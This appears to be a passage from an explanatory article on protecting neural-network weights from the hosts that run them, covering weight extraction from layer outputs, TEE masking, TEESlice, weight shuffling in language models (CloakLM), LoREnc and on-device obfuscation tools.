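A hidden layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, but each query returns an output from every neuron. If the host sees the sums before ReLU, 1,001 well-chosen queries reveal the whole layer. ReLU turns some of the sums into zeros, so the host needs more queries if it sees only the outputs after ReLU.

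The TEE can prevent this calculation by disguising the numbers it sends out. It can add a random number, such as 10, to an output of 1.4 before the ordinary processor multiplies the sum by a public weight of 0.5. The processor returns 0.5 × 11.4 = 5.7, and the TEE subtracts 0.5 × 10 to get the correct 0.7. The TEE needs a new random number each time, and it must have the amount to subtract ready in advance.

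*No Privacy Left Outside* also proposes TEESlice, a design that splits the network before training. The owner leaves a public network outside the TEE and trains only small private parts to run inside. The exposed weights are already public, so they reveal nothing about the private ones. This design suits owners who would build on a public network anyway, but an owner who has already trained every layer on private data would have to train the network again.

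### Disguised weights in language models

Language models are a likely target for attacks that use public weights, because many began as copies of open models. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, started from Kimi K2.5. An attacker with a disguised copy of such a model could compare each part with the public original.

*CloakLM* relies on shuffling a language model's weights in memory. If the software divided a 16-gigabyte model into two-megabyte blocks, the 8,000 blocks would have far too many possible orders to try. But a map of where each block went would take up only about 13 bits per block, or 13 kilobytes in total.

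The threat model excludes anyone who can read the map of where each shuffled block belongs or who controls the operating system, as a hospital does on its own server. If the model was derived from a public one, even a thief without the map could try to match each block with the corresponding public block, because shuffling doesn't change the numbers within a block.

*LoREnc* assumes the host can read everything except the keys, but its threat model excludes leaked keys and physical side channels. It offers no cryptographic proof, so an owner would have to rely on tests against known restoration methods. Those tests would need to include an attacker who starts from the closest public model, because that model may already contain most of what the disguise is meant to hide.

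Software obfuscation without protected hardware is weaker still. A tool such as *ModelObfuscator* can make a model inside an app hard to read, but the phone's processor must multiply real inputs by numbers that represent the weights. Someone who controls the phone can pause the program at that point and record both. An attacker who only wants the model's answers doesn't have to do this, because a tool like DeMistify can run the obfuscated model by calling the app's code.
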